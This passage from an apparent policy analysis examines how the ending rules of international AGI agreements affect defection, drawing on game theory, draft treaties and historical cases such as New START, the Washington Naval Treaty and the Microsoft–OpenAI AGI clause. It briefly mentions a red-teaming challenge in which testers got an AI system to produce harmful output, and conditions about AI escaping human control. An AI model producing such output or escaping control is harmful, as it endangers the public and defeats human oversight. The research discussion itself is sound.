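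Suppose nobody can predict the trigger until a warning arrives, such as a research result showing that AGI is close. The warning has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. Once it does, everyone knows that the agreement will end in exactly five years, and both members defect from then on. Until the warning, they have the same reason to restrain themselves as under a lottery with a hazard rate of 10 percent.

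In this case, the annual chance of the *warning* must stay at or below one third. In theory, the five years after the warning add nothing to deterrence, because no member expects restraint during them. The experiments suggest, however, that restraint might last for part of the countdown in practice.

A jump in forecasts can serve as the warning, even without an official announcement. If forecasts might jump from 10 to 40 percent at any time, cooperation can last until they do. Cooperation unravels only if members know in advance when the jump will come. Forecasts of AI progress differ so much that governments may never agree on which year that will be, let alone know that they agree.

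Warnings may also reach some members before others. Engineers at the joint project would probably notice a new capability well before foreign governments did, and the host country might learn of it from them. The other members would then be in the same position as a state whose partner has stolen a concealed end date, and they would need the same lower hazard rate, at most about 18 percent.

### AGI or 2045, whichever comes sooner

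Forethought's draft treaty combines a capability trigger, a countdown and a latest possible date. The members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years after AGI is developed, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If the project built AGI in 2030, they would have until 2035, but if it built AGI in 2043, they would have only until 2045.

The draft sets a high bar for AGI, which must be able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Until the project reaches that bar, nobody knows when the countdown will start, and this uncertainty could sustain restraint if AGI seems unlikely enough in any given year. The 2045 deadline means there is again a known last year. But if AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving each year from 2027, the chance of reaching 2045 without it would be only 15 percent, so the deadline is probably remote enough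 to tolerate.

The countdown is a more serious problem, because members would know the end date up to five years ahead, just when a breakaway would be most valuable. The drafters could replace it with an annual draw that has a 20 percent chance of ending the agreement. On average, the agreement would still last five years from the first draw, and members would always have four further years to lose. Even then, it would hold only if the payoff from defecting were no more than 5, and a state with access to AGI might easily gain more.

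Forethought also proposes physical safeguards for this period. Leaders of every founding member would have kill switches for the project's data centers. The project would encrypt its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and divide them among the founding members, so that no one could use them unless two thirds of those members agreed. These measures would make it harder for the United States, which would host half the computing power, to seize the project once it had built AGI. Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the kill switches. The safeguards also would not stop a member from training its own model elsewhere.

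The draft does not provide for the treaty to expire at the deadline, although the analysis above assumes that the agreement ends then. It requires new arrangements but does not cover what happens if the members fail to make them in time. If the new treaty still reserved frontier AI for the joint project, the benefits of restraint would continue, and members would have little reason to defect just before the changeover. The relevant hazard rate is therefore the chance that members either fail to agree or agree to drop exclusivity.

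Forethought's model is Intelsat, an organization that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. Its interim agreement (printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) also combined a trigger with a fixed date. A committee had to recommend definitive arrangements within a year of the first global system becoming operational, and no later than 1 January 1969. The parties were then to seek a new agreement that would take effect by 1 January 1970.

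According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the committee reported in December 1968, before the satellites covered every continent. So the fixed date, rather than the condition, apparently prompted the report. Negotiators did not agree on a text until May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years late. The interim agreement survived the delay because a separate article kept it in force until the new one took effect.

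The replacement also kept the common system. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, the organization's main purpose was to "continue and carry forward" it. But the new terms reduced American control. The United States, which had started with 60.1 percent of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5 percent, could now hold no more than 40 percent. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had to hand that role to Intelsat by 1979.

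Intelsat also became less exclusive. The interim agreement had ruled out regional systems, but the definitive one included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. If the successor to an exclusive AI arrangement had a similar procedure, exclusivity might end even though the organization survived.

Intelsat is weak evidence about whether members would defect before such a changeover. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but found that they lacked the technology. Under the interim agreement, any replacement also had to protect members' investments, so their stake would outlast the agreement.

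An AI treaty could copy Intelsat's rule that the interim agreement stays in force until its replacement takes effect. The year 2045 would then be a target instead of a latest possible date, and backward induction would have no last year to start from. But a member that liked the interim terms could stall the replacement. Under Forethought's draft, votes are based on equity, and amendments would need two thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, so it could probably block any terms it disliked.

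This would undermine one reason for making the arrangement temporary. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first project to build AGI might evolve into a world government, and so favors an explicitly interim and time-bound arrangement. A deadline offers little protection against that outcome if the dominant member can ignore it.

### Conditions to be agreed later

Finke considers a looser agreement, in which signatories limit the computing power for training an AI model and raise the limit in steps. Finke uses four criteria to grade the possible conditions for raising it: accuracy (whether the condition reflects the actual risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell if the condition holds), how much sovereignty members keep, and whether past treaties offer a good precedent.

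| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | medium | high | low | medium |
| Fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
| Global AI project created | medium | high | low | low |
| Progress in preparedness | high | medium | medium | low |
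| Condition specified later | not graded | not graded | high | medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The highest accuracy grade goes to progress in preparedness, which includes AI safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI.

None of the four criteria directly measures how far ahead members can predict the agreement's end, although that matters a great deal for unraveling. High verifiability may even make unraveling worse. If the agreement ends when a published score reaches a certain level, anyone can use past scores to estimate when that will happen. A panel's judgment is harder to predict, but also harder to verify.

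Raising the limit in steps helps somewhat. A member that expects the limit to rise next year gains only a year's head start by exceeding it now, and risks losing the benefits of all the remaining steps. The last step would still have the full end-game problem unless the limit remained in some form.

Finke recommends a deferred trigger. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

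This is modeled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose signatories committed to research before they were ready to commit to specific measures. But because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, Finke would impose the restrictions immediately and defer only the conditions for relaxing them. Experience with the restrictions might help the organization choose better conditions.

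The five-year mark resembles a known end date, but as with a fixed term that may be renewed, the chance of continuing can sustain restraint. Suppose members expect the next phase to last ten years on average once they have agreed on conditions. In the running example, a 20 percent chance of agreement is then enough to sustain restraint in year 5. If a lone defector would get 10 instead of 3, the chance of agreement has to be at least 90 percent.

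The two-year extension cannot sustain restraint by itself. If it were certain that members would extend the agreement but never agree on conditions, year 7 would be a known last year and backward induction would start there. The extension helps only by giving negotiators more time, which could be valuable but might also encourage them to put off hard decisions.

Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions so that the new organization cannot impose ones that are too lax or too strict. This gives each party a veto, so one that wants the agreement to end could refuse both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that approval by a designated subset of signatories could be enough if unanimity seems too unlikely. That would prevent a minor member from ending the agreement, but the subset would probably still have to include the states closest to the frontier.

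### No end date, and little freedom after leaving

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement of unlimited duration. Their draft would prohibit training AI with more than 10^24 floating-point operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it may not be long enough to solve the technical problems and be confident in the solutions. They would prepare for a halt lasting decades, which world leaders could shorten later.

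Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. But meeting these conditions would not end the agreement automatically. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would have to decide by consensus to amend the treaty, so either country could keep the restrictions in place.

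This is a sensible way to deter late defection. Even if scientists began to agree that superintelligence was safe, the members could not be sure which year would be the last, because either council member could still object. If both agreed to lift the restrictions, both would presumably expect to gain. The drawback is that one could hold the other to a halt that no longer served any purpose, or demand concessions for ending it.

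A country could still withdraw, but it would have to decide that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests and then give 12 months' notice. In effect, this is another trigger with a countdown, and the member that wants to leave decides whether the condition holds.

Scher and colleagues try to remove the advantage of leaving. During the 12 months, the departing state would have to remove its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them. After it left, the remaining members could still use sanctions, sabotage or military force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

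In the running example, a member that leaves on these terms cannot collect the payoff of 3, so it has no reason to leave in order to race. The threat may well deter a state that depends on imported chips. It is less credible against the United States or China. If either left, it would have to dismantle much of its AI industry under a rival's supervision, and the other might have to threaten a nuclear power with force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

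They also mention stronger measures, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. Enforcement would then depend less on threats, but governments would have to install the chips while they were still willing to cooperate. The draft does not require such chips.

### Who decides, and how members could cheat

A member that can bring about the condition can end the agreement early without breaking it. The agreement may also outlast its purpose if a member that wants it to continue can prevent the condition. Suppose the condition has a 10 percent chance each year of occurring on its own, and each of two members also has a 15 percent chance each year of bringing it about. The hazard rate is then 35 percent, slightly too high to sustain restraint in the running example.

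The simplest method is to let the members vote. They don't have to prove anything about the state of AI, and no outside body overrules them, but they may vote according to their position in the race instead of the evidence. It also matters what happens if they deadlock. Under Finke's proposal, the agreement ends unless the members agree to continue, which favors the member most eager to leave, while under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it continues unless the council agrees to end it, which favors the member most reluctant to leave. Forethought's draft leaves this open, so its members might argue about whether they still had an agreement.

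An expert panel should be better at judging the evidence, but members can influence who sits on it. Forethought's draft would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AI has reached the AGI level. The draft doesn't list choosing the committee as a major decision, so a simple majority could apparently do it, and the United States would hold a majority by itself. If it expected to lose votes under the definitive arrangements, as it did with Intelsat, it would have a reason to appoint experts who would start the countdown late. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft has already raised the question of who may declare AGI.

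Finke discusses asking an expert panel whether ending the agreement would substantially raise the likelihood of catastrophe, such as human extinction over the next 25 years. Governments might disagree with the panel about how cautious to be, or how much weight to give unemployment compared with more catastrophic harms. They might then see a binding answer as a threat to their sovereignty and refuse to join. Narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of stated problems, leave the panel less discretion. But companies that want to resume development would work on the listed problems, whether or not that made AI safer overall.

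A measured threshold makes the result harder to dispute, but members can still disagree about how to run the test. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the researchers opening the challenge to the public. A member that wanted the agreement to end could therefore propose a short, closed test, while one that wanted it to continue could insist on an open test with no time limit. The members could reduce this problem by agreeing on the rules before they know which systems will be tested, and by giving the most skeptical members money to hire testers.

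Members could manipulate incident counts in both directions. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A state could prolong the agreement by secretly causing more incidents, or end it sooner by not reporting incidents on its own territory. Even without manipulation, the count would be a poor measure of the risk from more powerful systems, because the agreement would have kept developers from building them.

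Another problem with an exclusive arrangement that has a capability trigger is that the joint project largely controls when the trigger occurs. Its managers could delay AGI for good safety reasons, or to keep their positions. They could also withhold test results or, since Forethought's definition depends partly on cost, overstate how much the system costs to run. Inspectors from several countries would need direct access to the systems and accounts, which would also give their governments early warning that the arrangement was about to end.

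Even honest members may disagree about whether the condition holds. If one concludes that it does and starts training its own model, its partner may see this as a breach and retaliate, which would end cooperation under a trigger strategy. The treaty should therefore keep every restriction in force until the vote, panel or test produces a decision, and set a deadline for it so that a member cannot prolong the agreement by disputing the evidence.

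## How endings have worked in past agreements

Parties to some other agreements had more to gain by breaking away than Intelsat's members did. Five of these agreements had quite different rules for ending, and how their members behaved gives some evidence of how a known or uncertain end affects restraint.

### New START: a fixed date

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years. The two governments could replace it sooner or, as Atomic Archive's *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) (2010)* explains, extend it by up to five years. Each could also withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* calls this withdrawal clause standard.

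The Trump administration used New START's first end date to bargain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), it had doubts about the treaty and suggested letting it lapse while negotiating a new one that would include China and cover all types of Russian nuclear weapon. No such treaty followed. On 3 February 2021, two days before New START was due to expire and two weeks after President Biden took office, the two countries agreed to extend it for the full five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Neither country had exceeded the treaty's limits in the meantime.

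New START allowed only one extension, according to the Russian news agency TASS. In the first term, good conduct could still lead to that extension. In the second, only a new agreement could keep the limits in force after 5 February 2026, and cooperation did get worse. In August 2022 Russia suspended American inspections of its bases, which the pandemic had already interrupted, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and Washington called the move legally invalid.

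The end date doesn't explain the timing very well, though. Russia suspended inspections three and a half years before the treaty ran out, but only six months after invading Ukraine, and it said the United States was obstructing Russian inspections. It also promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding data and notifications while keeping to the limits, which is closer to tit-for-tat than to a trigger strategy. In early 2025, the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

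With less than five months left on New START, President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. President Trump approved of the idea but did not follow it up, and the treaty expired. Russia had stopped cooperating on inspections but still asked for more time, perhaps because it valued the limits. Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in an AFP report on SpaceWar, was less generous. She said that inspections and mutual verification were the most important part of the treaty and that Putin's offer left them out.

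Another possibility is that neither country had much to gain by breaching the treaty early. The treaty did not count warheads in storage, which TASS calls "breakout potential" because a country could deploy them relatively quickly. A country that can expand its forces soon after a treaty ends has little reason to risk a breach just before then. The stored warheads also make conduct since February 2026 hard to judge. Neither country inspects the other's missiles, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether either has loaded more warheads onto them.

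New START's predecessor, START, expired more smoothly on 5 December 2009, fourteen months before New START took effect. Inspections lapsed in between, but the two presidents had promised to continue in the spirit of the old treaty, and the looser Moscow Treaty of 2002 still limited deployed warheads. Both governments also wanted the successor they were negotiating. This fits the idea that a valuable successor discourages defection near the end of an agreement, although relations between the two countries in 2009 were better in many other ways too.

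### The Washington Naval Treaty: an earliest date and a notice period

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the Americans or the British. Under Article XXIII (reproduced by ibiblio), the treaty would remain in force until 31 December 1936. If no party had given notice of termination two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. Notice by one party ended the treaty for all of them, and they had to meet in conference within a year of its end.

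Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest date. UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* lists the notice as effective on 31 December 1936 and the treaty as in force from 17 August 1923. It therefore lasted a little over 13 years. (Finke's summary, which has Japan giving notice at the end of a 24-year period, is mistaken.)

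For most of that time, the parties could build almost no new battleships. The Washington treaty barred them from laying most new keels for ten years from November 1921. Article 1 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 then ruled out replacement battleships from 1931 through 1936, with some exceptions (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The United States, Britain and Japan observed this pause to the end, including the two years after Japan gave notice.

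Britain, the United States and Japan all started building battleships within a year of the naval treaty's expiry. Britain laid the keels of two on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and the United States laid one in October. Japan started building the *Yamato* on 4 November, according to History Skills' *The Yamato battleship*. The *Yamato* came to more than 60,000 tons, well over the treaty's limit of 35,000.

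Ship design, which the treaty did not forbid, had begun much earlier. Japanese designers sketched future battleships in 1928 and 1929, when the original ban on new keels had only a few years left, but Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) notes that these designs stayed within the 35,000-ton limit. In October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, its naval staff asked for designs with 18-inch guns, although the treaty limited guns to 16 inches. According to NavWeaps, the navy disguised the guns from the start by calling them "special type 40 cm", which is about 16 inches.

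Japan said it gave notice because it objected to the ratio. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito called for ending the ratio system and abolishing or strictly limiting offensive warships. A Japanese statement in the newspapers of 31 December, preserved by Papers Past, complained that an inferior ratio hurt national prestige and said that Britain and America were receiving fair notice. By then, officers in the Japanese navy who saw the ratio as a humiliation had pushed out many of those who defended the treaties.

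On this account, Japan's government already wanted to leave, and the treaty's approaching end only determined when it could do so lawfully. The timing of the notice fits this, because Japan waited until the treaty's terms let it leave without a breach, which would have been much harder to excuse. Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but conceded that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

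It is harder to explain why the pause survived a two-year countdown. By backward induction, Japan's notice should have ended it in 1934, since everyone then knew the last day. The pause probably survived partly because battleships take a long time to build. The first of the British ships entered service almost four years after its keel was laid, and the *Yamato* took slightly longer. A navy that laid a keel a year early would have exposed itself to a response three years before it had a ship to use, and Japan could not have outbuilt the Americans in an open race. Breaking the pause early would therefore have gained a navy little, and might have left it worse off. Leaving by notice gave no navy a head start either, because it released every rival on the same day.

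The countdown also failed to produce a successor treaty that included Japan, which walked out of a naval conference in London in January 1936. That March, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan had not accepted the lower one by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the Americans armed their new battleships with 16-inch guns. Because Japan did not want this successor treaty, the prospect of it gave Japan no reason to hold back.

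Much of the cheating under the Washington treaty came early. For instance, Japan laid down the first of its Myoko-class cruisers in 1924, and the ships exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. The treaty still had twelve years to run, so its end can hardly have been the motive.

### The Iran nuclear deal: a date or a finding

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The deal had no single last day. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, gives the main dates, which depended on Adoption Day, 18 October 2015:

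- *Transition Day* would come after eight years, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use and that nothing suggested undeclared material or activities.
- *Termination Day* would come after ten years, provided that the earlier UN sanctions had not returned by then.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, on Transition Day the UN would lift its restrictions on Iran's missiles, the EU would end its remaining nuclear sanctions, and Iran would seek to ratify an agreement giving inspectors wider access. Some of Iran's commitments would last much longer, in several cases until January 2031.

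In Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it had reached the broader conclusion, but the agency never reached it, so Transition Day came on its calendar date in 2023. By then, the United States had left the Iran nuclear deal and restored its sanctions, in 2018. Iran had begun to exceed the limits in 2019, and from 2021 it enriched uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent. The UN missile restrictions lapsed automatically. The EU and British sanctions were easier to keep because ending them required a decision, and both kept them, citing Iran's violations.

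The next date, Termination Day on 18 October 2025, mattered more because the threat of restored UN sanctions would expire with it. Under Resolution 2231, any remaining participant could notify the Security Council that another had seriously failed to perform its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Diplomats called this *snapback*. It would expire more than five years before some of the limits it could enforce.

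Britain, France and Germany had to give notice by about 18 September to restore the UN sanctions on Iran before Termination Day. They did so on 28 August. Waiting longer would have pushed the last steps into October, when Russia, which opposed the sanctions, held the Security Council's presidency. The Europeans had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors return and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran did not satisfy them. The council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, three weeks before Termination Day.

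The date was only one of the Europeans' reasons to act. In June, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran had then restricted the inspectors' access, so the Europeans knew less than before about its uranium. But Iran had been in open breach since 2019, and the three governments had started a formal dispute in 2020 without taking it to the Security Council, so the approach of October 2025 best explains why they stopped waiting. The deadline also gave Iran a reason to stall, because the threat would expire if it could keep the talks going for a few more weeks.

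Here the party that would punish a breach had the last-minute incentive. A trigger strategy depends on punishment remaining available for as long as the agreement lasts. If the power to punish expires earlier, the members that hold it must use it before then or lose it. A random expiry would have spared the Europeans the rush in September, but also made waiting risky in every earlier year, so they might have acted sooner.

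The two sides then disagreed about whether the deal had ended as planned, even though it had a clause meant to settle when it ended. The Europeans held that the return of sanctions had cancelled Termination Day. Iran, with Russian and Chinese support, rejected the snapback as invalid and declared on 18 October that the resolution had expired.

### The nuclear test moratorium: no date

From late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva, relying on separate public pledges instead of a treaty. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for one year from 31 October 1958 if the Soviet Union also stopped. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November, and then all three countries stopped testing.

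The nuclear test moratorium at first had an announced end date. Eisenhower later extended the American pledge to the end of 1959. In August 1959, the Soviet government said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. Shortly before the American pledge expired, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again but promised to announce any resumption in advance. From 1 January 1960, the moratorium had no end date or inspections, and that promise was the only American commitment.

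The testing halt continued past both announced end dates and broke down when no end date was pending. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume tests, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest human-made explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere in earnest until April 1962. The Soviet Union's advantage from testing alone, which the example counts as a payoff of 3, lasted two weeks for underground tests and nearly eight months for atmospheric tests.

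The Soviet government blamed its return to testing on the Berlin crisis and on France, an American ally that had begun testing bombs in 1960 and had made no pledge. Moscow could argue that the French tests released it from its own 1959 pledge, but they had begun a year and a half earlier, so Berlin fits the timing better. Khrushchev was trying to force the Western powers out of the city in the summer of 1961, and large tests were a way to frighten them. His weapons designers also had new warheads that they could not fully assess without explosions. These motives are compatible, and each would have existed with or without an end date.

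Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July that tests would resume that autumn. So for at least seven weeks, the moratorium effectively had an end date that only the Soviet Union knew. The Soviet Union behaved as theory predicts an informed member would. It complied until it was ready to test, kept negotiating, and left its partners almost no time to respond.

Because the halt was open-ended, no country had a last day from which to reason backward, and the halt lasted 34 months among rivals who deeply distrusted one another. But it had no inspections or binding notice period, so the first country to leave could choose when to do so. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again accept a moratorium without inspection. The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from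 a distance, but not underground tests.

### Microsoft and OpenAI: a condition

Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria that would void the whole agreement. The best-documented example of an ending that depended on a condition alone is commercial. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI stated on its website in 2023 that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that an AGI system would fall outside Microsoft's licenses.

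This gave OpenAI control of the trigger and a reason to use it. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue. Under later terms, those payments would end with AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft feared a premature declaration, and Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI was considering one based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. This fear strained the partnership even though OpenAI never made the declaration.

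OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make the AGI condition in their agreement measurable. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) cites a report that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was easier to verify mainly because it measured profits instead of intelligence, and a company could make that much money without AGI or build AGI without making it.

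In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement in a joint statement. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several rights no longer depended on the same event:

| Right or duty | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue payments | when the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods | when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if sooner |
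| Microsoft's rights to models and products, including those built after AGI | after 2032 |

The panel could block a false declaration of AGI, but the statement gave it no power to declare AGI itself. OpenAI could still put off declaring AGI, although it would have kept paying Microsoft in the meantime.

The statement also partly resembled proposals for an exclusive arrangement. It said Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI alone or with others, which implies that it couldn't before. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, its models would be subject to a limit on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. The limit was well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so it restrained Microsoft little. Still, two AI developers had agreed that a declaration of AGI would lift a limit on training.

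On 27 February 2026 the two companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) announced another agreement. Microsoft would keep its license through 2032, but the license would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause was dead, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped both the clause and the panel.

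OpenAI said the new terms were simpler and more predictable. The deal also let OpenAI sell through Microsoft's competitors, while Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the products it resold, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). So the clause may have been dropped mainly as part of a trade over exclusivity. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would find it hard to value a company whose largest obligations might end after an expert judgment.

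It probably also mattered that the condition was getting closer. Reuters argued before the April deal that a vague trigger with so much money at stake made a dispute almost inevitable. It compared the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. After long legal fights over vague terms, issuers of these bonds moved toward triggers that anyone could observe, such as wind speed at a given place. There is no equivalent measure for AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that "we built AGI", while Microsoft's Satya Nadella preferred to wait for the world economy to grow by 10 percent. According to Reuters, Altman also said that OpenAI was no longer signing deals that end at AGI because AGI was a near-term prospect.

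Treaties with a capability trigger could face the same problem. Parties can accept a vague condition while it seems remote, but as it comes closer they see who would win or lose by it. These two companies could replace the condition by mutual consent and divide the gains in money. Governments might find it much harder to renegotiate in the middle of a race.

### Comparing the five

| Agreement | Rule for ending it | What the parties did |
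|---|---|---|
| New START | fixed date, with one extension | suspended inspections years early, but largely kept to the limits |
| Washington Naval Treaty | earliest date, then two years' notice | built no battleships during the notice period, except under the French and Italian exceptions, but designed them |
| Iran nuclear deal | staged dates, one of which a finding could bring forward | restored sanctions just before the power to do so expired |
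| Test moratorium | no date after 1959 | resumed testing with two days' warning |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | arrival of AGI | replaced the condition with fixed dates |

None of these agreements used a lottery or a secret date, and there seems to be no record of an arms-control treaty that did. The five cases were chosen because their endings differ, so they cannot show how often any kind of ending fails. They are also unusually memorable, and a fair count would have to include many quiet renewals. For example, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons reached the end of its initial 25 years in 1995, its members made it permanent.

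Even so, the cases do not much resemble the ten-year game. No party clearly timed an open breach of a central limit to the last year before a known end date. Iran's breaches followed the American withdrawal, and Russia's suspension followed the invasion of Ukraine. Wars, changes of government and old grievances did more to end cooperation than known end dates did, and they would have done so even if the dates had been random. The real hazard rate was therefore well above anything in the agreements' texts. Known dates mostly affected when parties bargained, gave notice or used powers that were about to expire.

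The movable end dates mattered less in practice than they seemed to on paper. The IAEA finding never came, and the two companies removed the AGI condition before anyone declared it met. Intelsat's negotiators also ended up working to a fixed date. Because parties argued about the conditions or waited for a set date, there is little experience of a condition actually ending an agreement.

Among these cases, battleship building and nuclear testing contrast most sharply. A battleship took about four years to build in a shipyard that was hard to hide, so a known end date did little harm. A nuclear test series could give a country an advantage within weeks, after preparations that rivals failed to notice, and the lack of an end date did not prevent a surprise. A large AI training run takes months and uses data centers that already exist for other purposes. Unless inspectors can see what those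 data centers are doing, a training run is probably closer to a test series, and an uncertain end date alone would not make up for how quickly and secretly a party could defect.

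## Secret preparation and the notice period

In the repeated game, a member is no better placed to break away after nine years of compliance than it was in year 1. Real members, however, can prepare to break away while they comply. A state can buy chips, secure electricity for data centers, hire engineers and collect ideas for better algorithms without training any model above the agreed limit, much as the Soviet Union prepared to resume nuclear testing in 1961 while still observing the moratorium. An uncertain end date does not prevent such preparation and may encourage it.

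### What members can build up

Much of this preparation may be legal. The MAGIC proposal limits training runs, so a member could own any number of chips, and Forethought's draft treaty expressly lets members buy the most advanced ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones as factories produce them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable AI without exceeding the training limit. But members could still use monitored chips to run existing AI systems, and a government that expelled the inspectors could use many of those chips for training.

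Knowledge is harder to control than hardware. Under an exclusive arrangement, the joint project would teach engineers from the member states how to build frontier systems, and some of them would eventually go home. A member could therefore become better prepared to break away simply by taking part.

### What readiness costs

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the ending rule affects preparation. Suppose a member needs L = 2 years to get ready to resume development, and each year of building or maintaining readiness costs k = 3. If the agreement ends when the member is unready and its rival is ready, the member loses D = 100. The units for k and D are unrelated to those of the ten-year game.

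If everyone knows the end date, the member starts preparing two years before it and spends kL, or 6.

Suppose a lottery ends the agreement without warning, at a hazard rate h of 5 percent a year. Each year of readiness costs k = 3 and protects the member from a 5 percent chance of losing D = 100, which is worth 5. In general, staying ready throughout is worthwhile if hD is greater than k. The agreement lasts 20 years on average, so the member can expect to spend k/h, or 60, which is ten times what it would spend under a fixed term of 20 years. The time needed to get ready makes little difference, because a member that starts on the first day is unprotected only if the agreement ends after just one year. It therefore spends an expected 60 to avoid an expected loss of 95.

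A random end date can thus lead members to stay ready to break away at all times, instead of rushing to prepare near the end. Permanent readiness costs more and is more dangerous in most years, because a member that is always ready can break away soon after it decides to. Such a member also stands to gain more from breaking away, which lowers the hazard rate that the agreement can withstand. With a late rush, inspectors at least know when to look hardest.

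At a hazard rate below 3 percent, standing readiness is no longer worthwhile, but the agreement would then last more than 33 years on average, which negotiators who want a short monopoly could not accept. At a rate of 20 percent, the agreement would last five years on average. Members would have an even stronger reason to stay ready, though they would spend an average of only 15 on readiness before the agreement ended.

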